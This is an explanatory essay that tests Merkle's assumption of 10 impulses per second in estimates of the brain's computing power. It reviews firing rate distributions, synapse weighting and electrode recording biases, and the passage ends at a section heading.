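# Neuron firing rates and estimates of the brain's computing power: does 10 impulses per second hold up?

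## The estimate and the terms it uses

An estimate of the brain's computing power is a figure for how much processing a human brain does each second, in units that allow comparison with computers. The most common method multiplies the number of synapses, the contacts through which nerve cells affect one another, by the average number of nerve impulses that reach each synapse per second. An early version, in the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), multiplies roughly 10¹⁵ synapses (a million billion) by about 10 impulses per second to get roughly 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second.

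This multiplication is a minor part of Merkle's article in the newsletter *Foresight Update*, which is mostly about the energy that nerve impulses use and also contains an estimate scaled up from the retina. His final range for the whole brain is 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the multiplication gives the upper end. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, lists eight later estimates made the same way, from 1990 to 2017. At least two of them, by Carver Mead in 1990 and Robert Freitas in 1996, also use ten impulses per second, so if that figure is badly off, their estimates are too.

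People wanted the number to judge when computers would catch up with the brain. Carlsmith cites the classic forecasts by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil of when available hardware would be in some sense equivalent to a human brain. Merkle made the same comparison using the TF-1, a parallel computer that IBM was building. He expected it to be working in 1991, with a speed of 10¹² arithmetic operations per second. He thought hardware able to outdo the brain would arrive soon, but he did not extend that prediction to software. Three decades later Carlsmith took up the question for Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might do the tasks that people do.

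### From one spike to the next cell

A neuron is a nerve cell, and the human brain has around 10¹¹ (100 billion) of them. Kandel describes a typical neuron in *Nerve Cells and Behavior*, a chapter of a standard neuroscience textbook. The neuron has a cell body, which keeps the cell alive, and tree-like dendrites, which receive signals. A single long axon carries signals away, and the swellings at the ends of its branches, called terminals, pass them on to other cells.

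At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 65 millivolts below the outside. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage by between a tenth of a millivolt and about 10 millivolts. These changes fade within a few millimetres, and they add up at the trigger zone, the stretch of membrane where the axon begins. If together they raise the voltage there by 10 millivolts or so, channels in the membrane open and positively charged sodium flows in. The sodium raises the voltage further, which opens more channels and lets in more sodium.

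This runaway loop produces a spike, a swing of about 100 millivolts that lasts about a millisecond. Neuroscientists also call it an impulse or an action potential. Spikes are all-or-nothing, which means that a push below the threshold produces no spike, and a push that reaches it produces a spike of the same size no matter how strong the push is.

The spike travels down the axon at 1 to 100 metres per second, and the membrane regenerates it on the way, so it does not shrink. The axon divides near its end, and the spike enters the branches. At a terminal, the spike lets in calcium, which can cause small sacs to release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the narrow gap between this neuron and the next. The neurotransmitter crosses the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron. Channels then open, and the receiving neuron's voltage shifts slightly up or down. Such shifts may add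 up to make that neuron spike.

A spike is one event at the trigger zone but a great many events at the synapses. Carlsmith calls one spike reaching one synapse a "spike through synapse", shortened here to "spike arrival". Merkle's figures of 10¹⁵ synapses and 10¹¹ neurons average 10,000 synapses per neuron, so each spike would cause about 10,000 arrivals. Multiplying the firing rate by the number of neurons instead of the number of synapses would give 10¹² events per second, rather than Merkle's 10¹⁶.

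A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it produces per second, measured in hertz (Hz). The textbook figure *Recording Neuronal Stimulation* shows a neuron that fires 12 spikes per second at baseline, more when other cells excite it and fewer when they inhibit it. That baseline is close to Merkle's 10, but one neuron in an illustration is not evidence of the average rate.

The rate also matters to neuroscientists because it is part of how neurons convey information. A neuron's spikes are nearly identical, so their size carries no message, and Kandel concludes that only their number and the intervals between them do. He quotes the physiologist Edgar Adrian, who found in the 1920s, working on sensory nerves, that a sensation is intense when the impulses are crowded together and feeble when they are widely spaced.

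### Operations, and the formula

"Operation" is a much looser term than "spike". Carlsmith uses it for any mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer can implement and that the analyst chooses to treat as basic. One example is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as digits times a power of a fixed base. Engineers state a machine's speed in FLOP/s, the number of FLOPs it can do each second.

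Merkle considered the units of his day, the megaflop (a million FLOPs) and the mip (a million instructions per second), and thought neither quite suited the brain. He proposed counting synapse operations. With that choice in view, his sentence is a case of a more general formula:

> operations per second = synapses × spike arrivals per synapse per second × operations per arrival

He states only two of these factors. The last is implicit and equals one, because he counts synapse operations, and each impulse arriving at a synapse is one operation by definition. The full calculation is 10¹⁵ × 10 × 1 = 10¹⁶.

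This 1 is a definition, so no experiment could show that it is wrong. But comparing the result with a computer's speed is a problem, because the TF-1's 10¹² was in FLOP/s and the brain's 10¹⁶ was in synapse operations per second. The brain is 10,000 times faster than the TF-1 if each arrival counts as one FLOP, and a million times faster if each counts as a hundred. Merkle mentions both quantities within a few paragraphs of each other but does not say how to convert between them.

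The middle factor is also ambiguous. It clearly has to mean an average firing rate if the product is to count anything, because a synapse operates only when a spike arrives. Merkle uses that term in his conclusion, where he describes the calculation as the number of synapses times "the average firing rate". But he also calls the factor the synapses' "speed of operation", which sounds like the fixed clock speed of a chip.

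Merkle applies a firing rate, which is a property of neurons, to synapses. His formula requires the average number of impulses arriving at each synapse per second, which might be called the synapse-weighted rate. This equals the average firing rate of neurons if busy neurons have, on average, as many outgoing synapses as quiet ones. The average over neurons is too high for the formula if the busiest neurons have unusually few outgoing synapses, and too low if they have unusually many. Merkle does not discuss this, perhaps because he thought it not worth the space in a calculation to the nearest power of ten, which would be reasonable if the discrepancy is small.

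In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle (1988) reported estimates of the number of synapses that ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. He called the hardware figures behind estimates of this kind "rather poor" and added that synapses need not all contribute to memory. The following year he used the top of that range. The bottom, at the same 10 impulses per second, would have given 10¹⁴ operations per second.

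### Where the 10 comes from

Merkle's source for "10 impulses/second" is the second edition of *Principles of neural science* (1985), a 979-page textbook by Eric Kandel and James Schwartz, but he gives no page number. He does give page numbers for a book on ion channels, for Moravec's *Mind Children* and for two other works on nerve cells. He cites Kandel and Schwartz once more, for the brain's power consumption of 25 watts, again without a page number. The page number is also missing from the version Merkle posted to the internet newsgroup sci.nanotech in June 1989, two months before the article appeared in print, so the newsletter's editors did not cut it.

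It is also unclear whether the reference is for the synapse count, the rate, or both, because it comes at the end of a phrase that contains the two numbers. A textbook is a plausible source for the count. Page 175 of the 2013 edition, which Carlsmith quotes, says that an average neuron forms and receives 1,000 to 10,000 connections, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the brain.

The rate is harder to trace. A newcomer would look first in "Nerve Cells and Behavior", the second chapter of Kandel, Schwartz and Jessell's *Principles of Neural Science* (4th edition, 2000). Kandel explains there that a stronger input produces more frequent spikes, which release more neurotransmitter, but he gives no average firing rate for neurons in general.

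*Propagated Signaling*, the 2013 edition's chapter on the spike, opens by describing the refractory period, a brief time after each spike when the neuron's ability to fire again is suppressed, which limits its firing rate. *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a survey by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, puts the maximum rate between 250 and 1,000 Hz for most neurons. Average rates of 0.1, 10 and 100 Hz are all possible under that maximum.

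No passage supporting 10 impulses per second has been identified in the 1985 edition. One may exist, since a textbook of that size contains many recordings and could include a remark about typical rates in some part of the cortex or spinal cord. But the multiplication uses an average over every synapse in the brain, not a rate typical of the cells in one experiment.

Merkle's wording is consistent with reading the number as a rough estimate. In the sentence just before it, he says to count the synapses and then "guess" how fast they operate. People also repeat figures like ten without a source. AI Impacts gathered informal statements about firing rates and found values from below 1 to 200 per second, including "around 10x per second" from a computational neuroscientist on a question-and-answer site. None of the statements came with references, and the group had little confidence in them.

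The figure of 10 impulses per second is therefore best treated as an informed guess, even though it cites a reputable book. That isn't evidence against it, since guesses by well-read people are often right to within a factor of ten. But the citation adds almost no support, so the case for the figure has to rest on measurements. Based on those, both later reviews give lower rates. Carlsmith considers 10 Hz possible but probably too high and uses 0.1 to 1 Hz for his own estimate, while AI Impacts has a best guess of 0.1 to 2 Hz.

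### What has to be true

Because the formula is a product, an error in any factor changes the total in proportion. A firing rate ten times too high makes the estimate ten times too high, unless another factor is too low. The figure of 10¹⁶ is a sound estimate of the brain's speed only if all of the following hold, at least roughly.

1. The average rate is near 10 per second, with the neurons that hardly ever fire included in the average.
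2. That rate applies to all the synapses. It may come from recordings of a few kinds of cell in a few regions, and the other cells and regions have synapses too.
3. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. A count of 10¹⁴ would remove a factor of ten by itself.
4. A spike arrival is a fair unit of computation. One arrival should do about as much work as another, and not much of the brain's computing should happen anywhere else, for instance within the dendrites.
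5. The product can stand next to a computer's speed. Someone has to say how many FLOPs an arrival is worth, and also why a machine that performs that many per second would be able to do what a brain does.

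## What an average firing rate is an average of

"Firing rate" can refer to several different numbers. A single neuron has a maximum rate, which is the fastest it can fire, and a driven rate, which is how fast it fires while an experimenter presents something that excites it. A population of neurons has a median rate, which half of them exceed, and a mean rate, which is their total spikes per second divided by the number of neurons. Within one small patch of brain, the largest of these numbers can be almost a hundred times the smallest. Merkle's multiplication requires a mean, and strictly speaking a mean over synapses, so a published rate is of little use for checking his figure of 10 impulses per second unless we know which kind of rate it is.

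### How fast a neuron can fire

The sodium channels that produce each spike limit a neuron's maximum firing rate. Soon after they open, they become inactive, and no change of voltage can reopen them in that state. According to Monash University's *Action potential phases*, this absolute refractory period lasts about a millisecond, and nothing can evoke a second spike during it. The channels recover over the next few milliseconds, while potassium is still leaving the cell and holding its voltage below the resting level. A second spike is possible during this relative refractory period, but it takes a stronger stimulus than usual. AI Impacts cites 3 to 4 milliseconds for all the channels to recover.

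A firing rate is one divided by the gap between spikes, so gaps of 1 to 4 milliseconds give the maximum of 250 to 1,000 Hz that AI Impacts estimates. Real neurons stay well below the top of that range. The encyclopedia entry *refractory period* says that nerve fibres rarely fire above a few hundred times per second naturally, and PhysiologyWeb, a teaching site, says that physiologists routinely observe rates of up to 200 to 300 per second. The simulated cell in *A model for studying the energetics of sustained high frequency firing* could fire steadily at up to about 650 spikes per second. The recovery of its sodium channels limited the rate, and at 600 spikes per second, barely 80% of them were available again when the next spike was due.

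Many neurons cannot fire even 100 times per second. *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons* describes tests on slices of brain tissue that surgeons had removed from young epilepsy patients. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, responded reliably to 20 electrical pulses per second but not to 50 or 100. Fast-spiking interneurons, which inhibit other cells, responded reliably at all three rates.

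A neuron's mean firing rate depends mostly on its long silences, while its maximum rate depends on the shortest gap between spikes. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022), a review of spiking statistics, notes that pyramidal cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fire in bursts with spikes about 5 milliseconds apart, whether their mean rates are high or low. If such a cell fires three spikes in a burst and then nothing for ten seconds, its rate briefly reaches 200 Hz but averages 0.3 Hz.

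### Driven rates, means and medians

Driven rates are high partly because experimenters often search for the stimulus that makes a particular neuron fire most, such as a tone of a certain pitch or a line at a certain angle. *Sleep Promotes, and Sleep Loss Inhibits, Selective Changes in Firing Rate*, a study of the visual cortex, distinguishes each neuron's rate when the screen is blank from its highest rate, which occurs in response to its preferred orientation. Averaging the highest rates of many neurons would describe a brain in which every neuron received its preferred input at the same time.

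Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, avoided this by playing the same sounds to every neuron. They held a glass pipette against one cell at a time in the auditory cortex of awake rats, which let them find cells without waiting for spikes. Before the tones began, their 145 neurons had a median rate of 2.8 spikes per second and a mean of 4.9. During and just after the tones, the mean rose to between 5.4 and 7.0, depending on the moment, but the median fell to between 2.0 and 2.7. So a few cells produced the extra spikes, and the typical cell fired no faster than before.

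Half of the neurons showed no detectable response to any of the sounds tested. At any instant, fewer than 5% were firing more than 20 spikes per second above their baseline, although some exceeded 50 spikes per second when stimulated. The cells could fire quickly despite their low averages, since the shortest gap between two spikes was 4 milliseconds in the median neuron, a momentary rate of 250 Hz. The same recordings therefore give firing rates of about 3, about 5, over 50 and 250 spikes per second, depending on the measure, and only the 5 is a mean. That mean is probably a little high, because Hromádka and colleagues counted only cells that fired at least once.

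People seem to confuse the mean and the median. *Logarithmic distributions prove that intrinsic learning is Hebbian* (Scheler, 2017) lists 4.95 as the median for the same rat recordings, which is nearly the mean given in the original paper. The discrepancy may instead come from the curve-fitting, since Scheler had to reconstruct many of the distributions from published histograms. Either way, a reader who took the median from that table would be off by a factor of 1.8.

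### Why the mean exceeds the median

In the rats, 23 neurons, 16% of the sample, produced half of all the spikes, which raised the mean above the median. When Hromádka and colleagues plotted the logarithms of the rates, they got something close to a bell curve. A distribution like this is called lognormal, and on an ordinary scale it has many low values and a long tail of high ones.

Buzsáki and Mizuseki (2014), in *The log-dynamic brain*, reviewed recordings from rats, monkeys and people and found that firing rates followed a lognormal or similar distribution among the principal cells of every cortical region studied so far. The rates of individual neurons spanned at least four orders of magnitude. Scheler found the same kind of distribution in the cerebellum and the midbrain, where neurons fire much faster.

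A lognormal distribution arises when many independent influences multiply one another, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Buzsáki and Mizuseki suspect that something like this happens in the brain, where most interactions multiply rather than add. Levenstein and Okun describe another route. If neurons' inputs follow an ordinary bell curve, but a neuron's rate rises more than in proportion to its input, the rates will have a long upper tail.

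Two numbers are enough to describe a lognormal population, the median and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the rates, written σ. The mean follows from them:

> mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The share of all spikes that comes from a given busiest fraction of neurons depends only on σ. That share is Φ(σ − z), where z is how many standard deviations above the middle of the bell curve the fraction begins, and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below x. In the rat recordings, the mean was 1.75 times the median, which implies a σ of about 1.06. The formula then gives the busiest 16% of neurons about 52% of the spikes, compared with a measured share of 50%.

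Now take an invented population with a median of 0.3 Hz and a σ of 1.5.

1. The mean is 0.3 × e^1.125, or about 0.9 Hz, three times the median. About 77% of the neurons fire more slowly than this average.
2. A rate of 10 Hz is 33 times the median. The natural logarithm of 33 is about 3.5, which is 2.34 standard deviations up, so about 1% of the neurons exceed 10 Hz.
3. The busiest tenth begins at z = 1.28. Its share of the spikes is Φ(0.22), or about 59%.
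4. The 1% above 10 Hz produce about 20% of the spikes, and the slower half of the population produces less than 7%.

A textbook could print a genuine recording of a neuron from this population firing 10 times per second, but that rate would be about eleven times the mean. The median would be too low by a factor of three. A small sample can also underestimate the mean, because fifty neurons picked at random would more often than not include none of the 1% that fire above 10 Hz. Their average would then tend to be near 0.75 Hz instead of 0.9 Hz.

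The lognormal curve is only an approximation. Levenstein and Okun found that the gamma distribution, another skewed curve, fitted recordings from mice better, because the brain has more very slow neurons than a lognormal curve predicts. This matters little for the multiplication, since very slow neurons add few spikes. The slower half of the neurons produced 4.1% of the spikes in one set of pipette recordings from mice and 8.7% in a larger set made with silicon probes. The same share in the invented population falls between the two.

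The distribution's median is much less certain than its shape. For a column of mouse sensory cortex, Levenstein and Okun estimate that about 15% of neurons are silent, which they define as firing less than once per 100 seconds, and that about a quarter fire faster than 10 Hz. Their fitted curve implies a mean of roughly 7 Hz with the silent neurons included, not far from Merkle's figure. So a skewed distribution doesn't by itself show that 10 Hz is too high. The mean depends on which regions and cell types the recordings cover.

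### From neurons to synapses

The synapse-weighted rate counts a neuron with 10,000 output synapses ten times as heavily as one with 1,000. Let neuron i fire rᵢ spikes per second and have kᵢ output synapses. If each spike reaches all of them, the neuron causes rᵢ × kᵢ spike arrivals per second. Adding these up over all neurons, and dividing by the total number of synapses, gives the average number of arrivals per synapse:

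> synapse-weighted rate = Σ(rᵢ × kᵢ) / Σkᵢ

Multiplying this rate by the number of synapses gives back exactly the total number of arrivals per second.

Suppose that 90 of 100 neurons fire at 1 Hz and the other 10 fire at 11 Hz. Together they produce 200 spikes per second, so the mean per neuron is 2 Hz however their axons branch. The synapse-weighted rate, however, also depends on how many synapses each neuron's axon forms.

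| Synapses per quiet neuron | Synapses per busy neuron | Arrivals per second | Total synapses | Synapse-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 Hz |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,010,000 | 910,000 | 1.1 Hz |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,190,000 | 190,000 | 6.3 Hz |

Each neuron's firing rate is the same in every row, but the rate to use in the formula changes almost sixfold. It always stays between 1 and 11 Hz because it is an average of the neurons' own rates.

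For a larger population, the definition rearranges into a form that shows how much the weighting can matter:

> synapse-weighted rate = mean rate × (1 + ρ × CVᵣ × CVₖ)

Here ρ is the correlation between neurons' firing rates and their numbers of output synapses, and CVᵣ and CVₖ are the coefficients of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the rates and the synapse numbers. In the lognormal example above, CVᵣ is about 2.9. If CVₖ were 0.5, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the average rate from 0.9 to 1.3 Hz, and a correlation of −0.3 would lower it to 0.5 Hz. A tenfold increase would require a perfect correlation and a CVₖ slightly larger than CVᵣ. So the weighting probably won't raise a mean of 1 Hz to Merkle's 10 Hz, but it could easily double or halve an estimate.

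Buzsáki and Mizuseki give some reason to expect a positive correlation. They write that thicker axons have larger terminal arbors, the branching ends that carry the synapses, and typically come from neurons with high firing rates. If so, the synapse-weighted rate would be above the mean. But they cite only one study for each half of the claim, and a larger arbor does not necessarily have more synapses. The pattern also may not hold across different types of neuron. In the rat recordings, the seven most responsive neurons all had narrow spikes, which suggests that many were inhibitory interneurons, whose outputs may differ from those of pyramidal cells.

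Averaging over a longer period does not remove the problem. Buzsáki and Mizuseki report that the same neurons tend to stay busy through sleep, waking and exploration, even when a rat enters a maze it has never seen, so the synapses of those neurons keep receiving more than their share of spikes. The weighting would hardly matter if neurons took turns being busy, because each would then have much the same rate over a day.

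### Clock speeds and bits per second

Popular articles often compare a neuron that fires 100 or 200 times per second with a processor whose clock ticks a billion or more times per second. AI Impacts quotes an example from *MIT Technology Review* that compares an entire modern chip, which handles 10¹³ bits per second, with a single neuron, which fires roughly 100 times per second.

A comparison of clock speeds gives some indication of serial speed, the number of steps that can follow one another in a given time. In half a second, a neuron firing at 200 Hz produces 100 spikes, while a one-gigahertz clock ticks 500 million times. The brain therefore cannot complete a task in that time if it needs millions of steps in strict order. The total number of operations also depends on how many parts work at once. If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses and each receives one spike per second, there are 10¹⁵ arrivals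 per second. A single one-gigahertz processor core that does one operation per tick does 10⁹ operations per second.

The opposite error is to multiply by the peak firing rate. If each of 10¹⁵ synapses receives 200 impulses per second, the total is 2 × 10¹⁷ per second, but this assumes that every neuron fires at burst speed all the time. Some published estimates use 100 or 200 Hz.

The second look-alike has the same number as Merkle's. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate human information throughput at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. One of their cases is a skilled typist who copies 120 words per minute. At five characters per word, that is 10 characters per second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Their other cases,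 which include memorising digits, reading and solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, range from about 5 to 50 bits per second.

These figures measure behaviour, not how much work the brain did to produce it. A computer can run all day to answer one yes-or-no question and output a single bit. Zheng and Meister stress that the senses take in far more information than behaviour puts out, by their estimate about 10⁹ bits per second, or a hundred million times as much.

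The same article also estimates the information carried by spikes, which could add to the confusion. Zheng and Meister assume that each spike carries about 2 bits and that the average cortical neuron fires a few spikes per second, so one neuron transmits roughly 10 bits per second, the same as the typist's overall rate. At Merkle's rate of 10 spikes per second, the neuron would transmit about 20 bits per second.

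## What electrodes record and which neurons they miss

Most measured firing rates come from electrodes that sit just outside neurons and detect their spikes. These electrodes can't detect a neuron that stays silent, so the average rates they give tend to be too high. To check Merkle's 10 impulses per second against recordings, we need to know how many neurons the recordings missed as well as how fast the others fired.

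### From a voltage trace to a list of neurons

When a neuron fires, current crosses its membrane and briefly changes the voltage in the surrounding fluid. A nearby electrode picks up a change of only 20 to 100 microvolts, at least a thousand times smaller than the change inside the cell. That figure comes from *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* (Pelkonen, Pistono and colleagues, 2021), a review that compares recordings from human brains with those from lab-grown neurons. The signal weakens with the square of the distance from the cell.

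Software typically keeps only the part of the signal between 300 and 3,000 Hz, which removes slow fluctuations. It then marks a spike wherever the voltage crosses a threshold, often four to six times the standard deviation of the background noise. One electrode can pick up spikes from many neurons, so the software groups the spikes by the shape of their waveforms, a step called spike sorting. Each group is called a unit, either a single unit if its spikes seem to come from one neuron or a multi-unit if they come from several.

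Sorting errors change the measured rate. A multi-unit's rate is the sum of its neurons' rates, so counting it as one neuron gives too high a rate. If the software misses a neuron's smaller spikes, or splits its spikes between two units, the measured rate is too low.

Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of contacts, make sorting easier because one spike reaches several contacts at once. Even so, in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025), only 75,708 of the 621,733 units produced by sorting (12%) passed as well-isolated neurons. The recordings came from 699 probe insertions across 279 brain areas in 139 mice, which were turning a small wheel to move a picture on a screen.

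To pass, a unit needed spikes larger than 50 microvolts and few pairs of spikes closer together than one neuron's refractory period allows. A unit failed if the detection threshold had probably cut off many of its smaller spikes.

The other 88% of units all produced spikes, but they failed because the software could not assign those spikes cleanly to one cell. Neurons that never fired are not among the 621,733 units. The International Brain Laboratory says in *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* that many of the 75,708 neurons have low firing rates and may be invisible in its video of the map.

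An average over those 75,708 neurons would not be the mouse brain's mean firing rate. The probes followed a grid, so large regions supplied more neurons, and some regions yielded well-isolated cells more readily than others. Meshulam and colleagues warn that sorting may be harder where cell bodies lie closer together. Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, tested the procedure by aiming probes at the same brain location in ten laboratories. The number of good neurons per contact was about the same in their data as in two earlier datasets, but it differed strongly between cortex, hippocampus and thalamus. Firing rates were reproducible across laboratories, so careless experimenters are unlikely to have caused large errors, but a bias in the method would affect all ten laboratories alike.

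Pipette recordings, like those that Hromádka and colleagues made in rats, can include neurons that never fire, because the experimenter detects a cell by a rise in electrical resistance at the pipette's tip, not by its spikes. In whole-cell recording, the experimenter seals a fluid-filled glass pipette to the cell's membrane and breaks through to measure the voltage inside. In cell-attached recording, the pipette touches the membrane but does not break it. Both methods usually record one cell at a time, so a typical experiment has tens of neurons rather than thousands.

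### Human recordings

Researchers can usually put electrodes into a human brain only when the patient needs surgery or an implant anyway. Pelkonen and colleagues found that average rates in the cortex were typically between 0.1 and 1.4 Hz, although some studies reported 4 to 7 Hz. They think the differences most likely come mainly from how each team detected and sorted spikes, and partly from exactly where the electrodes were.

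Two studies of the middle temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain, show how large such differences can be. Peyrache and colleagues recorded from it during sleep with a grid of silicon needles. Pyramidal cells averaged about 0.3 Hz and interneurons about 2 Hz. Interneurons made up 24% of the sample, so the overall mean was about 0.7 Hz. In a 2016 study of the same region, the rates were 1.9 to 2.6 Hz for pyramidal cells and 6.4 to 8.1 Hz for interneurons. With the same mix of cells, the overall mean would be 3.0 to 3.9 Hz, four to five and a half times as high. Sleep does not explain the gap, because the rates in the 2016 study hardly differed between sleep and waking.

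Other recordings come from deeper in the brain, where surgeons sometimes implant depth electrodes in people with epilepsy to find where their seizures start. Fine wires at the tips of these electrodes can pick up single neurons. *MTL neurons phase-lock to human hippocampal theta* (Schonhaut, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from such wires in 28 patients navigating a virtual environment. *Human neuronal firing varies with the frequency of local field potential oscillations* (Jourahmad, Mathura and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 19 patients who were awake and resting, also made with such wires.

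| Region | Schonhaut and colleagues: median, with middle half of neurons (Hz) | Jourahmad and colleagues: average (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 1.6 (0.6–4.7) | 2.6 |
| Entorhinal cortex | 2.3 (1.0–5.5) | 2.5 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 3.1 (1.4–6.8) | 2.9 |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | 2.0 (0.9–4.9) | 0.8 |
| Posterior cingulate cortex | – | 3.0 |
| Amygdala | 1.5 (0.6–3.7) | – |
| Parahippocampal gyrus | 2.2 (0.8–4.5) | – |
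| Superior temporal gyrus | 3.4 (1.4–8.6) | – |
| All units | 2.0 (0.8–5.0) | 2.6 |

The 2.6 Hz at the bottom of the last column is an average of the regional figures, weighted by the number of neurons in each region. The figures in the two columns differ more than they appear to, because one column gives medians and the other gives averages. Schonhaut and colleagues found that their rates followed a lognormal distribution, so the spread of the middle half of the rates gives an estimate of the mean. That estimate is about 5 Hz, which is half of Merkle's figure and the highest of the recent human results here.

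That 5 Hz is probably too high for single neurons, because the 1,854 "neurons" in the sample include multi-units. The 357 that Jourahmad and colleagues analysed were all single units. The patients in the two studies were also doing different things, so we can't tell from these studies how much of the difference in firing rate is due to spike sorting.

Neuropixels probes have since given denser samples from single spots in the human cortex. In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) recorded 685 neurons at nine sites in the superior temporal gyrus, an area important for understanding speech, while eight patients listened to sentences during awake brain surgery. Of these neurons, 420 (61%) responded to the sentences, a share that will help later in judging recordings that include only responsive cells.

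### What illness, surgery and anaesthesia may change

Leonard and colleagues put their probes into tissue that surgeons were about to remove to treat epilepsy or a tumour. Epileptic tissue behaves abnormally even between seizures. Silva, Marathe and colleagues (2026) studied the brief abnormal bursts of activity that such tissue produces, recording 1,152 neurons at nine sites in four patients (*Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges*). The recordings lasted roughly 9 to 23 minutes, with between 71 and 309 bursts at each site.

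Between 23% and 85% of the neurons at a site changed their firing around these bursts. Some fired more and others less, so the bursts could have raised or lowered the average firing rate. Silva and colleagues also suggest that tissue where seizures start may have fewer detectable neurons than healthy tissue, and that movement and electrical interference during surgery further reduce the number detected.

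Patients without epilepsy would make a useful comparison. Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, recorded 146 neurons from six people who were having a tube fitted to drain fluid from the brain. But the patients' average age was 62.5, and age may also affect firing rates. Zang, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task*, studied 149 mice and found that older animals had higher firing rates in parts of the cortex, striatum, midbrain and hippocampus, but lower rates in two areas of the thalamus.

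Anaesthesia has a larger effect. Pelkonen and colleagues cite a human study in which the anaesthetic propofol reduced the average firing rate in the cortex by more than 80%. Neurons that average 1 Hz under propofol could therefore average 5 Hz or more when the patient is awake. Natural sleep seems to lower rates less. One study found that the average rate in the hippocampus fell from 2 Hz in waking to 1.2 Hz in dreaming (REM) sleep, and the 2016 study of the temporal cortex found no significant change.

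A biased choice of neurons can partly hide the effect of anaesthesia on firing rates. In *Response Adaptation in Barrel Cortical Neurons Facilitates Stimulus Detection*, neurons in mice anaesthetised with urethane fired 0.9 to 1.7 times per second without stimulation, depending on their depth in the cortex. All 66 neurons responded to whisker touches. Anaesthesia should make such an average too low for a waking brain, but leaving out unresponsive neurons may make it too high, and these errors may not cancel out.

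### Neurons that do fire 10 times per second

Some recordings show average rates close to Merkle's figure or above it. In 1997 Baddeley and colleagues reported that neurons in the temporal cortex of awake macaques averaged 18 Hz while the monkeys watched a video and 14 Hz while they looked at a blank screen. AI Impacts quotes this study and an earlier one in which neurons in the visual cortex of unanaesthetised cats averaged 8.9 Hz. If the whole brain resembled these samples, 10 Hz would be about right.

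Baddeley and colleagues used only cells that responded to visual stimuli. AI Impacts therefore thinks the macaque and cat figures are roughly ten times too high, which would bring the macaque rates down to 1.4 to 1.8 Hz. But leaving out unresponsive cells can't easily explain such a large difference. If 61% of the neurons an electrode could detect were responsive, as in the human speech recordings, and the other 39% never fired, the macaque mean would still be 8.5 Hz with the blank screen and 11 Hz with the video. The rest of a tenfold reduction would have to come from neurons that the electrode never detected, or from a much smaller responsive share in that part of the macaque brain.

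Cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, fire much faster. Purkinje cells carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer to the deep cerebellar nuclei, which send signals to the rest of the brain. Sarnaik and Raman (2018), in *Control of voluntary and optogenetically perturbed locomotion by spike rate and timing*, made cell-attached recordings in awake mice on a treadmill. Purkinje cells averaged 93 spikes per second at rest and 119 while the mice ran. Neurons in the deep nuclei averaged 85 at rest and 101 during running.

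Purkinje cells' high firing rates are sustained, not brief peaks in response to a well-chosen stimulus. The cells fire about 50 times per second even in slices of young rodents' cerebellum where drugs have blocked all input from other neurons. Sarnaik and Raman targeted parts of the cerebellum involved in running, so the exact averages might be different elsewhere, but any average that excludes Purkinje cells still omits some of the brain's most active neurons.

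Purkinje cells receive much of their input from granule cells, which are tiny, tightly packed and the most common neurons in the brain. Powell, Mathy and colleagues (2015), in *Synaptic representation of locomotion in single cerebellar granule cells*, made whole-cell recordings from 27 granule cells in mice that were awake but sitting quietly. The cells averaged 0.12 spikes per second, and 62% did not fire at all, even though granule cells received about 60 excitatory signals per second. An electrode outside the cells would have missed most of them because they were silent, and an average over the rest would have been at least two and a half times too high.

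In seven granule cells that Powell and colleagues recorded both at rest and during walking, the average firing rate rose from 0.09 Hz at rest to 5.3 Hz during walking. The spikes often came in bursts, with a momentary rate of about 106 Hz. The walking periods lasted between 17 and 65 seconds, so the 5.3 Hz average comes from only a few minutes of data.

Bursts can be much faster than that. *High Frequency Burst Firing of Granule Cells Ensures Transmission* (van Beugen, Gao and colleagues, 2013) describes a mouse granule cell that fired very little at rest but responded to puffs of air on the whiskers with bursts that averaged 358 Hz and reached 816 Hz. Over 15 puffs, it fired 26 bursts of about 11 spikes each. The experimenters delivered a puff every ten seconds while searching for cells. If they kept that interval during the recording, the cell averaged only about 2 Hz.

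Granule cells are so quiet at rest that van Beugen and colleagues had to stimulate the animals to find them, using air puffs for the mice and rotation for the rabbits. They were likely to miss any granule cell that did not respond, so their sample probably favored active cells.

### How many neurons are missing

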